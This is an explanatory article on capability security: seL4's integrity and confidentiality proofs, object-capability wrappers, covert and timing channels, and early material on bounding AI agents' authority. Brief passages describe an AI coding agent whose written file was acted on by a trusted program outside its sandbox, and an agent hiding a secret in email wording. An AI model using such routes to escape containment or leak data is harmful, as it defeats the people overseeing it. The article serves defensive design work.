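The condition on Grant is the most restrictive of the four. If one component can send capabilities to another, each must have Everything authority over the other. But the subject can't have that authority over a different label, so the two components must share a label. The theorems then don't limit what either can do to the other, much as in the take-grant closure, where a grant link merges two groups.

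Sewell and colleagues give a reason for each direction of the transfer. A sender that places a capability in the receiver's storage can take it away later, which gives the sender some control over the receiver. In the other direction, a sender may already be waiting when the receiver makes a call to collect the message. The kernel completes the transfer during that call, so in the model the receiver appears to have created the new rights itself.

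They saw no strong reason to forbid a trusted component from granting rights to an untrusted one when the policy already allows the recipient to have them. But stating this exception precisely was "intricate and difficult", and they hadn't needed it. So a designer who wants to grant new rights across a boundary while the system runs has to use a trusted component, like the router manager, and verify it separately.

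The team first tried two versions of a more direct proof that matched each seL4 call to a series of steps in the take-grant model. Both stalled. One seL4 call can do the work of several take-grant steps. If a capability moves or disappears partway through the call, the next take-grant step may no longer be allowed, even though the call as a whole is harmless. Comparing each state with a fixed policy removed the need to match the steps.

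### From the specification to the C code

The proof is 10,500 lines of Isabelle/HOL, including the access controller example, and took about ten person-months. Sewell and colleagues found no behaviour that broke integrity, and they didn't have to change the kernel. An earlier proof had already exposed a few access control violations in the specification involving rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities to threads, and the developers had removed those rights.

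Sewell and colleagues proved both theorems about the specification. The functional correctness proof carries them over to the C code by showing that the code does only what the specification allows, so a limit on the specification's behaviour also limits the code's. The guarantees about programs' memory carry over directly.

For the kernel's private data, the guarantee that carries over to the C code is about what the data represent. The C code records which capabilities came from which others in a linked list, where each entry points to its neighbours. When a program deletes one of its own capabilities, the kernel may have to update a pointer in a neighbouring entry that the program doesn't own. Strictly speaking, the program has then caused a change outside its own label. The specification represents the same record as a table from each capability to its parent, in which the deletion affects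 only the program's own entries. The guarantee is still enough for a programmer who wants to know whether another component can interfere.

A compiler could still introduce an error when it translates the C code into processor instructions. *The seL4 verification project*, from the research group that created seL4 (Trustworthy Systems), lists proofs that rule this out for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

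### Capabilities in the processor

CHERI, an extension to processor instruction sets, puts capabilities into the processor itself. A pointer carries limits on how a program may use it and which memory it can reach. A hidden tag marks genuine capabilities, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to forge or widen one. This allows much smaller compartments than an operating system usually provides, down to parts of a single program.

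*Rigorous Engineering for Hardware Security* (Nienhuis et al., 2020) proves that the set of capabilities that running code can reach doesn't grow until a defined domain transition occurs. The transition hands control to different code with its own capabilities, for example when a program calls another compartment or an error passes control to the operating system. The result covers any sequence of ordinary instructions between two transitions. To bound a run that includes transitions, an analyst also needs to know what the code on the other side does, just as the access controller needs a separate argument about its manager. The theorem is about the definition of the instruction set, so a chip with a design fault might not satisfy it.

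### Which versions of seL4 have the proofs

Developers can build seL4 for many processors and with different features, and each combination needs its own proof. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the proofs completed for each one. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, has since reported two more. In June 2026 it completed the functional correctness proof on RISC-V for the kernel's mixed-criticality (MCS) extensions, which support running critical real-time tasks alongside less important ones. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, where integrity had already been proved.

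| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and authority confinement |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS extensions | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No |

Small changes in configuration can affect which proofs apply. The 32-bit Arm configuration with floating-point support, for example, has only the functional correctness proof. The integrity theorem doesn't cover seL4 on an ordinary Intel server.

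The proofs also cover only one processor core, as Lewis (2024) said in the conference talk *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*. They assume that each kernel call runs without interference, which is false if two cores can change the kernel's data at once. Proofcraft is now extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028.

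### Hardware, boot code and devices

Even in a fully verified configuration, the proofs don't cover some parts of the system, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code handle kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware access, and about 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into its initial state. The proofs assume that all this code is correct, that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly.

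Devices are a larger gap. Many network cards and disk controllers use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious device could overwrite the kernel, and no check inside the kernel would stop it. The proofs therefore hold only if such devices are absent or behave correctly, which in practice means somebody must verify their drivers. Many chips include a unit that restricts where devices can write, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account.

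In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier and Liu (2024) argue that these conditions don't match modern hardware. They describe a modern chip as a distributed system of untrustworthy firmware, in which the processor that runs seL4 is only one part. They propose to model the hardware formally and use the model to derive which components the kernel has to trust.

Experience with seL4 suggests that faults tend to occur in the parts the proof doesn't cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since that proof was completed in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was completed. The Foundation promotes the kernel, so it isn't neutral, but it also reports defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the hardware assumptions.

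The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes three serious examples:

- On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority over memory could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The fault affected verified configurations and every earlier version of the kernel.
- On Arm processors running virtual machines, the kernel failed to save and restore one register properly when it switched between threads. One guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read.
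- On 64-bit Intel processors, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel. This affected only unverified configurations.

The register fault let one program change another's state without permission, which the integrity theorem is meant to rule out. The fault doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proofs assumed that the code that switches between threads was correct. Barry (2026), who works on the proofs at Proofcraft, notes that a related problem made the 64-bit Arm proof harder, because a virtual machine's data can stay in the processor's registers after a switch.

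For version 17.0.0, the developers then audited more of the code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the issues this release fixed. Such audits make faults in that code less likely, but they give the same kind of assurance as testing.

### The starting state

Both theorems also need a starting state that refines the policy. A person handing out thousands of capabilities could easily make a mistake. Developers can instead describe the intended distribution in a language called capDL, and an initialiser program sets the system up to match when it boots. The seL4 Foundation lists a proof that the initialiser does this correctly for the main 32-bit Arm configuration, and Proofcraft has begun the equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm.

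The initialiser can guarantee only that the system matches its description. If the designer of the access controller mistakenly gave the router write access to both networks, the policy could still be well-formed, the initialiser would set up the system as described, and both theorems would hold. The router could then copy data from one network to the other without exceeding its authority.

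## Do limited permissions mean limited effects?

Limited permissions don't guarantee limited effects, as the password file example showed. How much a program can do through other programs depends on their code. Suppose an agent can't write to a file but can send requests to a helper that can. If the helper writes whatever text it receives, the agent controls the file's contents as fully as if it had write permission. If the helper only adds a dated line to the end of the file for each request, the agent can add lines but can't erase anything, even though the permissions are the same.

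In 2026, researchers found that an AI coding agent could stay inside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, while a trusted program outside acted on a file the agent had written.

### Bounds from references and bounds from code

Miller compares several ways of working out what a program can do. Applied to the helper that only adds dated lines, they give different answers:

| What the analyst works out | Agent's access to the file | Difficulty |
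|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | None | Trivial |
| Eventual permissions | None | Intractable in general |
| Eventual authority | Exactly the lines it can get added | Intractable in general |
| Bound on authority from references and known code | Adding dated lines | Depends on the code |
| Bound on authority from references alone | Any change at all | Easy |

The permission rows miss the agent's indirect access, so an analyst can't use them to show that an arrangement is safe. Both bounds on authority include every effect the agent can cause, but the one based on references alone also includes effects it can't cause. If the file must never lose a line, an analyst who relies on that bound has to reject this arrangement, although it is harmless. To accept it, the analyst has to reason about the helper's code, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

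Miller recommends using both methods. An analyst should assume that an unfamiliar program will do anything its references allow, and should rely on behaviour only for programs whose code they understand. An AI agent is an unfamiliar program, but the helper may be only a few lines of code that an analyst can study.

### Wrappers that limit authority

Programmers use this deliberately. They put a small program, a wrapper, between a client and a valuable object, so that the client gets less than the full capability. Passing on a reduced capability in this way is called attenuation. One of the simplest wrappers lets a client read a memory cell without changing it:

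```
make_reader(cell):
    read():
        return the contents of cell
    return read
```

The client receives `read` but never `cell`. Even this wrapper is safe only if the cell's contents are themselves safe to share, a condition that Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) make precise in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. If the cell holds the number 2, the client just learns a number, but if it holds a reference to a second cell, the client can use that reference to change the second cell. EROS's weak capabilities solve the same problem for folders.

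Miller's caretaker, the forwarder that its owner can switch off, is a simplified version of a design that Redell published in 1974:

```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    forward(request):
        if enabled: return target(request)
        else: fail
    switch_off():
        enabled = false
    return forward, switch_off
```

The owner gives `forward` to the client and keeps `switch_off`. Both functions share the variable `enabled`, which nobody else can reach.

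When the owner switches the caretaker off, the client loses its authority over the target, but no permission changes. The client never had permission to use the target, and it still has permission to call `forward`. Some researchers later argued that capability systems can't support revocation at all, but their analysis covered only permissions and so missed this loss of authority.

Audits can go wrong for the same reason. Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of every subject with permission to access an object. A client that works through a caretaker wouldn't appear on the list. Miller points out that this can happen without carelessness or malice, because people who follow good security practice will hand out caretakers instead of direct references.

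The caretaker has a weakness of its own. Suppose the target is a folder, and the client asks it for a file. The folder returns a direct reference to the file, the caretaker passes it on, and the client can go on using the file after the owner has switched the caretaker off. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it, in either direction:

```
make_membrane(target):
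    enabled = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        forward(arguments):
            if not enabled: fail
            result = x(wrap each argument)
            return wrap(result)
        return forward
    switch_off():
        enabled = false
    return wrap(target), switch_off
```

The client now receives a wrapped file, and anything it gets from that file is wrapped too. A single call to `switch_off` disables all the wrappers. References the client sends to the folder also need wrapping, because otherwise the folder could call the client's object directly and pass it an unwrapped file. Plain data goes through unchanged, since revoking access can't undo what the client has already read. The membrane stops the two sides from connecting directly, even if both try, provided they have no other route to each other.

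Designers could build such features into the kernel instead, but then any mistake in them could affect every program. A caretaker runs as an ordinary program with a reference to one target, so a mistake in its code can do no more damage than someone could do with that target.

### A mint and its purses

A wrapper can also enforce a rule about numbers. *Capability-Based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) builds a simple electronic currency from object capabilities. A mint creates purses that hold balances. Creating money requires access to the mint, and someone who has only a purse can just move money.

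The code depends on sealing, an idea that Morris published in 1973. A sealing pair consists of two functions. `seal` puts a value in a box that nobody can look inside, and only the matching `unseal` can open it. In simplified form, the mint works like this:

```
make_mint():
    seal, unseal = a new sealing pair
    make_purse(balance):
        require balance ≥ 0
        take(amount):
            require 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance
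            balance = balance - amount
        purse has these methods:
            get_balance(): return balance
            sprout():      return make_purse(0)
            get_take():    return seal(take)
            deposit(amount, source):
                withdraw = unseal(source.get_take())
                withdraw(amount)
                balance = balance + amount
        return purse
    return make_purse
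```

Suppose Alice has 100 units, Bob has 50, and Alice wants to pay Bob 10. Alice shouldn't hand over the main purse, because anyone who holds a purse can empty it into their own. Alice instead creates an empty purse for the payment:

| Step | Alice | Payment purse | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none | 50 | 150 |
| Alice calls `sprout` | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Alice deposits 10 in the payment purse | 90 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
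| Bob deposits 10 from the payment purse | 90 | 0 | 60 | 150 |

Bob moves the money straight away, because Alice may have kept a reference to the payment purse and could take the 10 units back.

Now suppose Alice is hostile and tries to get more money:

- Alice asks to move 200 units out of the purse that holds 90. `take` refuses because the amount exceeds the balance, and the deposit stops before it adds anything.
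- Alice creates an empty purse and tries to deposit −1,000 in it from the main purse. Without the lower limit, `take` would raise the main purse to 1,090 and the empty one would fall to −1,000. The total would still be 150, but Alice could spend the 1,090 and abandon the debt. The lower limit blocks this.
- Alice writes a fake purse that reports a balance of a million. To deposit from it, the genuine purse has to unseal a box that the fake one supplies. Alice can't make such a box, because `seal` is private to the mint. The fake could supply a box from one of Alice's real purses, but then the money would come out of that purse.

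`deposit` therefore enforces the conservation of money. It adds an amount only after the same amount has been subtracted from a genuine purse from the same mint. The amount can't be negative or exceed that purse's balance. Every purse operation keeps the total constant, so by induction any sequence of them does too.

A bound based on references alone can't rule out clients creating money. Every purse needs access to `make_purse` for its `sprout` method, so a chain of references leads from each client through a purse to the power to create money. An analyst who ignores the code has to assume that any client might create a million units. The code prevents this because `sprout` always passes zero to `make_purse`.

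The argument also assumes that operations on a purse happen one at a time. If two deposits of 80 from a purse holding 90 both passed the check before either subtracted anything, 160 units would arrive elsewhere. Programmers have traditionally presented the mint as an example that needs local operations, where the caller waits for each operation to finish. Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* describes an alternative that uses only messages whose sender doesn't wait for a reply.

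### Isolating programs on one web page

Informal arguments about wrappers are easy to get wrong. Yahoo's ADsafe let untrusted adverts add elements to a web page through a library function. The function refused to create a script element, since a script could run any code. It compared the requested name with "script" before using the name to create the element. But an advert could supply an object instead of a name, and JavaScript converts an object to text each time a program uses it as text. The object could produce "div" when the function checked the name and "script" when it created the element.

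Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010), in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, found this hole and two others in ADsafe, whose developer promptly fixed them. They also found that Facebook applications could communicate by attaching messages to a built-in function that all the applications shared. Facebook's designers had apparently not intended this.

Maffeis and colleagues then asked what a language must guarantee to isolate such programs from each other. They define a program's authority as an upper bound on the memory it could read or write. In a language they call authority safe, one program can add to another's authority only by writing to memory the other can read. It can add only authority it already has, or authority over newly created memory.

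Their isolation theorem is about programs that run one after another on the same page. It covers every set of programs, in any authority-safe language, that meets two conditions at the start:

- No program has authority to write anything that a later program has authority to read.
- No program has authority to do anything on a list of forbidden actions.

If both conditions hold, no program can interfere with a later one or perform a forbidden action. The theorem assumes that the language is deterministic and that programs don't interrupt each other. Maffeis and colleagues proved that two restricted versions of JavaScript are authority safe, one of them based on Google's Caja, a system for running untrusted code in web pages.

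This theorem can show that programs are isolated from each other, but it is of little use for analyzing a program that legitimately holds a wrapper, because it defines authority to include everything reachable through references. By that definition, a client with a read-only wrapper counts as able to write.

### Giving a wrapper to arbitrary code

*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) illustrates the gap between permissions and effects with a ticket dispenser. A private counter starts at 0, and each call to the dispenser returns the current number and raises the counter by 2. An untrusted program can call the dispenser but has no direct reference to the counter. When that program finishes, the counter should hold an even number that is at least zero.

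No proof based only on the reference graph can establish this. Devriese and colleagues imagine adding an operation to the language that extracts every reference held inside a function. The language would still satisfy the bound based on references, because the stranger's program could already reach the counter through the dispenser. But the program could now extract the counter and set it to −7. A proof about the dispenser therefore has to rely on the language keeping a function's variables private.

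Their own theorem starts with a rule about effects, such as "all printed text is in capitals". If the stranger's program receives a wrapper that converts text to capitals before printing it, and has no other way to print, then everything it prints is in capitals. In general, if everything a program receives obeys the rule, the program obeys it too.

The theorem covers every program in the language and every rule that meets a few conditions. The conditions exclude rules that no choice of capabilities could enforce. For example, a rule can't dictate what value the stranger's program returns, or allow two actions individually but forbid doing one after the other. A rule can still limit the program to one printed message, because a wrapper can record in memory that it has already printed.

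Devriese and colleagues proved the theorem for a core version of JavaScript without exceptions or prototypes (the mechanism that lets JavaScript objects inherit from one another). The proof also requires that the language have no changeable global variables. The theorem does not guarantee that the stranger's program will ever finish.

The theorem also applies to two hostile programs that share a stack, a list where the last item in is the first out. One program may only add items and the other may only remove them. These limits hold because the stack accepts only constants, such as numbers and text. If it accepted functions, the first program could put its own "add" function on the stack. The second could then remove that function and use it to add items, which the designer meant to prevent.

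### Proofs that programmers can reuse

Devriese and colleagues verified particular programs that use wrappers. Swasey and colleagues specified the wrappers themselves, so a programmer can verify a caretaker once and use the result in many programs. Their language also lets programs run at the same time, and they checked every proof with the proof assistant Coq.

A value is "low-integrity" if code that receives it can't extract a reference to private memory from it. Numbers are always low-integrity. A function is low-integrity if, whenever it is given a low-integrity value, it returns only low-integrity values and breaks none of the trusted code's rules.

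To state those rules, the trusted code contains assertions, which are conditions that should be true whenever the program reaches them. For example, a programmer might create a private cell containing 2, share a read-only wrapper for it, and assert that the cell still contains 2. The main theorem, robust safety, has these parts:

| Part of the theorem | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted code | Someone has proved that it returns only low-integrity values |
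| Untrusted code | Any surrounding program with no assertions and no memory addresses written into it |
| Starting point | Empty memory |
| Guarantee | No assertion fails in any state the combined program can reach |

The untrusted code must not contain assertions, because an attacker could include a false one. It also must not contain addresses, but this doesn't really restrict programmers, who can't write addresses in this language anyway. The guarantee covers runs of any length, including ones that never end.

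Swasey and colleagues prove specifications for sealing, the caretaker and the membrane. For the caretaker, the programmer chooses a condition that must hold whenever outsiders have access. In one example, outsiders must always see an even number in a cell. The trusted code switches the caretaker off, writes 1, writes 0 and switches it back on, so no outsider can read the 1. A lock makes `switch_off` wait until any call in progress has finished.

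Robust safety protects the trusted code's data from corruption. It doesn't stop untrusted code from learning secrets or guarantee that any program keeps working. The language is also much simpler than the JavaScript in a browser, and Swasey and colleagues describe their manual proofs as often tedious. Type-checking takes less effort because compilers do it automatically. *Capabilities* (2018) shows for a small language that type-checking is enough to bound an expression's effects by the capabilities it can access. This can limit which resources the code uses, but proving that a mint conserves money still requires reasoning about arithmetic.

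### What the definitions leave open

Miller's thesis defines permission and authority in words. The formal definitions by Drossopoulou and colleagues also separate bounds based on references from bounds based on behaviour. Precise definitions make it possible to prove how the bounds relate, but they don't provide a way to calculate a program's exact authority.

What counts as a permission also depends on where the analyst draws the line between the platform and the programs running on it. At the kernel level, a caretaker is an ordinary program, so its client has only indirect access to the target. A programmer who uses caretakers as building blocks might treat the right to call one as a basic permission. Miller concludes that permission depends on the level of description, while authority is the same at every level. Two audits of the same system could therefore list different permissions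 and both be correct.

Miller's account of authority is also limited to effects that programs produce through the system's official rules, so it leaves out leaks through timing and similar channels.

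## Can a confined program be stopped from leaking information?

So far, a confined program can be stopped from leaking information in only some ways. Researchers have proved that the seL4 kernel can stop programs from leaking information through memory and the kernel's own data. They are still working on a proof for leaks through timing. The bounds in the previous sections limit what a program can change, but a program that can't change anything outside its own area may still pass on a secret.

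### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program whose owner must not receive the data. KeyKOS's factory later addressed this situation. The customer can tell from wrong results that the service did its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds:

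| Kind of channel | How the information gets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service writes something that an outsider can read | A file in the owner's directory |
| Legitimate | The service hides data in an output it is supposed to produce | The amount on the bill, which the owner also sees |
| Covert | The service uses an effect that nobody meant to carry information | How heavily it loads the machine |

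Later researchers use "covert channel" more broadly, for any route not meant for communication, and divide covert channels into storage and timing channels.

A program can leak information through storage that is hard to recognise, such as whether a file is open. Suppose the operating system doesn't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, and that the service can read a certain file and the service's owner can write to it. To send a 1, the service opens the file, and to send a 0, it leaves the file closed. The owner tries to open the file for writing, and a refusal means 1. Two more files, used in the same way, signal when a bit is ready and when it has been received. The service can send any amount of data like this without writing anything. To close the channel, the operating system can give the service a private copy whenever someone else wants to write to the file,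 so that the writer can't tell the service had it open.

Lampson proposes several rules for confinement:

- No memory: a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise its owner could call it later and collect the data.
- Total isolation: a confined program calls no other program. This would be enough, but it is impractical because it also rules out requests to the operating system.
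- Transitivity, a weaker alternative to total isolation: any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too.
- Masking: the customer determines everything that the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job.
- Enforcement: the operating system makes the service's effects on covert channels match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

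Lampson thought an operating system could follow these rules, but doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that closing the covert channel seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. A less demanding option, which Lampson also mentions, is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

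### How a small leak adds up

Limiting the rate of a leak doesn't limit the total amount leaked. Suppose a confined program can either delay a response or send it promptly, and an outsider can always tell which it did. Each response then carries one bit. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, so 256 responses are enough to leak one.

| Responses | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Total leaked in a year |
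|---|---|---|
| One per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 3.9 megabytes |
| One per hour | 10.7 days | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One per day | 256 days | 46 bytes |

Noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Lampson points out that a suitable code can get information through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero. If the outsider reads each bit correctly with probability *q*, information theory gives the most that each response can carry:

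*C* = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

An outsider who is right 51% of the time learns about 0.0003 bits per response. At that rate, leaking the key takes roughly 890,000 responses, or about ten days at one per second. After *n* responses, the outsider can learn up to *nC* bits, where *C* is the channel's capacity in bits per response. This limit grows indefinitely unless *C* is zero.

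The owner of a key can replace it before all of it leaks. If each hourly response leaks at most one bit, a 256-bit key that is replaced every day leaks at most 24 bits. Replacement doesn't protect a secret that can't be changed, such as a medical record.

### When a leak gives someone power

A leaked password, unlike a leaked medical record, lets the recipient do something new. In the earlier example with the bank, suppose the agent can use the internet and the payments program knows the password to the bank's website. If the payments program leaks the password through a series of delays, the agent can log in and move money, even though no reference connects the agent to the payments program. So where a password or key is ordinary data, a bound on authority fails unless there is also a bound on information.

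A program can't pass on a capability by leaking data if the system stores capabilities apart from data. On seL4, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design, a program refers to a capability by its position in the program's own table, so leaking that position gives the recipient no rights.

A covert channel can still help two hostile programs cooperate. If one holds a capability to make payments, the other can secretly tell it whom to pay. But the first program could have made those payments anyway, so an analyst who assumed it was hostile has already accounted for them.

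### Boebert's objection

In 1984, Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine, in which capabilities alone control access to storage, can't enforce multilevel security. Under this policy, every program has a clearance level and every piece of data has a classification level. Two rules keep secrets from moving down:

- The Simple Security Property: a program may read only data at or below its own level.
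- The \*-Property (pronounced "star property"): a program may write only to data at or above its own level.

Miller and colleagues set out the argument with two programs, Alice at the low level and Bob at the high level, and one segment of memory at each level. The system grants every capability that the rules allow:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | write |
| Bob | read | read, write |

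The attack takes three steps:

1. Alice stores its capability to write to the low segment inside the low segment.
2. Bob reads the low segment, which the rules allow, and obtains that capability.
3. Bob reads secrets from the high segment and writes them to the low segment, where Alice can read them.

Other researchers cited this argument as evidence that capability systems can't solve the confinement problem. Miller and colleagues reply that the argument works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a designer can let Bob read data from the low segment without letting it fetch capabilities from there. The argument's second step then fails, and the system still fits Boebert's definition because capabilities alone control access.

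Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert was right about systems such as Amoeba, where a capability is a string of bits, although designers have modified some of these systems to avoid the problem. The argument fails as a claim about capability systems in general. But the reply covers only ordinary reading and writing, so Bob might still be able to signal to Alice through delays.

### The seL4 confidentiality proof

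Sewell and colleagues had proved a limit on what programs on seL4 can change, but not on what they can learn. In their 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved confidentiality for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C.

The system is divided into partitions, each of which can hold anything from a single program to a complete copy of Linux. The threat model assumes that every program is malicious once the system has started, that all the programs work together, and that the attacker knows all the code and the system's configuration. A policy derived from the access control policy defines which partitions may send information to which others. Partition A may send information to partition B if A can affect anything that B can read or that the kernel reveals to B.

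The theorem compares two runs of the system that start in states differing only in a secret that B isn't allowed to learn. After any number of steps, everything B can observe must be the same in both runs, so B can't work out anything about the secret. Murray and colleagues call this property nonleakage.

As with the bounds on authority, checking each kind of step once is enough. There are two main cases:

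- If the running partition may not send information to B, the integrity theorem shows that the step changes nothing B can observe.
- If it may, what B observes afterwards must depend only on the earlier contents of B, the running partition and the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which partition runs next.

Most of the effort went into the second case. Murray and colleagues had to show, for instance, that a switch between partitions leaves nothing behind in the processor's registers, and that sending a one-way message reveals nothing about the receiver to the sender. They also added a scheduler that follows a fixed timetable, so that no partition can influence when another runs.

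Carrying the result over to the C code was harder than for integrity, because code that does only what its specification allows can still leak. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number function whose specification lets it return any integer. A version that returns a secret number meets that specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove from the specification every choice that could affect what programs observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

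The proof uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability to it, so a program might learn whether another partition still had a capability to the object by deleting its own. Murray and colleagues avoid this by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, in a place no program can reach. This makes the links between partitions permanent.

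The theorem also requires that partitions can't pass capabilities to each other, that devices don't use direct memory access, and that the kernel's timer is the only interrupt, so drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data. The theorem suits a fixed arrangement of partitions much better than an agent that receives new capabilities from outside its partition as it works.

The proof doesn't cover timing or any hardware state that the kernel never reads. If developers moved seL4 to a chip with extra registers and forgot to clear them, one partition could leave data there for another, and the proof might still succeed.

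### Leaks through the processor's caches

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Two programs that share a processor can communicate through its caches even if neither can access the other's memory:

1. The receiver reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. The sender runs. To send a 1, it reads a lot of its own memory, which pushes the receiver's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
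3. The receiver reads its memory again and measures how long this takes. A slow read means 1.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argue that operating systems should prevent such leaks in the same way that they already protect memory. They built a version of seL4 that does the following:

- It divides the larger caches between partitions.
- It clears the smaller caches and similar processor state whenever it switches partitions.
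- It waits until a fixed time before it starts the next partition, because the time needed to clear a cache depends on what the previous partition did.
- It gives each partition its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's use of the cache can also carry a signal.
- It keeps interrupts meant for one partition from arriving while another is running.

An item's address in memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the operating system can divide the cache by giving each partition memory that uses a different part, called a colour. The number of colours is the cache size divided by the product of the page size (the unit in which the system hands out memory) and the number of items that can share one position in the cache. The Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested has 4-kilobyte pages and eight items per position, so its 256-kilobyte cache has eight colours. Its 32-kilobyte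 cache has only one, so the system can't divide it and has to clear it.

In one test on that processor, a program signalled to another through its choice of system calls. Without the full protection, the channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in less than a second. With the full protection, the estimate fell to 0.0006 bits every 2 milliseconds. Ge and colleagues describe a leak of that size as closed or negligible. If the estimate reflects a real leak, however, the channel still carries 0.3 bits per second, and sending the key would take about 14 minutes. The estimate was also above 0.0001 bits, the most that sampling noise would explain under their statistical test. They acknowledge that measurements can never prove that a leak doesn't exist.

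One channel on the Intel processor clearly stayed open. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need next and loads it early, because the leak shrank sharply when they turned the prefetcher off. Dividing the cache to prevent leaks slowed most of their benchmark programs by less than 2%.

### The unfinished proof of time protection

A proof about timing can't rely on an exact model of the processor, because manufacturers deliberately leave many details unspecified. Buckley and colleagues instead work with the set of all memory addresses that a partition's activity might touch, including those the kernel touches on its behalf. They prove that no sequence of accesses to those addresses affects the timing another partition observes. The result depends on the kernel never touching an address outside the set, and on the hardware providing reliable ways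 to clear its state and to wait until a fixed time.

The Intel and Arm processors that the group tested don't fully meet the hardware condition. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform, now meets it. A single instruction clears all the state inside the processor core and waits until a set time, and the platform's largest cache can be divided flexibly and cleared one part at a time.

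Proving that the kernel meets its own condition has taken longer. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison (2026) reported that the group's original method broke seL4's existing proofs and that more than 685 breakages remained after many repairs. The group now aims to prove the invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. This proof and its extension to the C code were still in progress.

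The planned proof covers only completely isolated partitions. One-way communication is harder, even in the arrangement that Miller and colleagues defended against Boebert. When Bob reads the low segment, it changes the cache's contents. Alice can then detect the read by timing its own access to the segment, so a permitted read sends information down to the low level. In tests on seL4, the leak disappeared when the system copied the data between separate areas of memory instead of sharing one area, but this added 19–34% overhead per page. The group is now building a faster version that uses Cheshire's cache, but has not yet verified it.

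Like seL4's existing proofs, the finished proof would apply only to a single processor core. Buckley and colleagues leave out competition for the connections between cores and memory, the state of memory controllers, and physical effects such as heat, power use and sound.

Time protection also can't close Lampson's legitimate channels. Ge and colleagues accept that covert channels can't be prevented in a public cloud, where customers' programs can communicate with the outside world. An AI agent that is allowed to send email can similarly hide a secret in its choice of words. Under Lampson's masking rule, the user would have to determine the whole message. Keeping the secret from the model altogether is safer, and some agent designs use a type system to help do this.

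### Why leaks are harder to bound than changes

A proof that a bank record is protected from changes must cover every way of changing it. This is possible because a processor's instruction set describes what each instruction does to memory. Protecting a secret requires knowing everything that a receiver could observe, including timing, but the instruction set deliberately doesn't define how long anything takes, so a processor can work exactly as specified and still leak the secret.

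The integrity theorem can put an exact limit on the memory a program may write to, but the confidentiality theorem holds only for the channels in its model. A channel outside the model can carry more information the longer the program runs.

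## How is an AI agent's authority bounded in practice?

Developers bound an AI agent's authority by placing a program between the model and its tools that carries out only the actions a person has authorised. Simple versions use a list of permitted commands or ask the user to approve each risky step. Two systems from 2026, TACIT from the Lausanne university EPFL and L3M from Amazon, add a type checker, the part of a compiler that works out what kind of value each piece of code produces and rejects code whose pieces don't fit together. Both assume that an attacker may already control the model.

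*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for going beyond lists of permitted actions and user approvals. Users tire of confirmation requests and tend to ignore them. A list is applied to one action at a time, so an agent could read a secret in one permitted step and send it to a stranger in another.

### TACIT: code in place of tool calls

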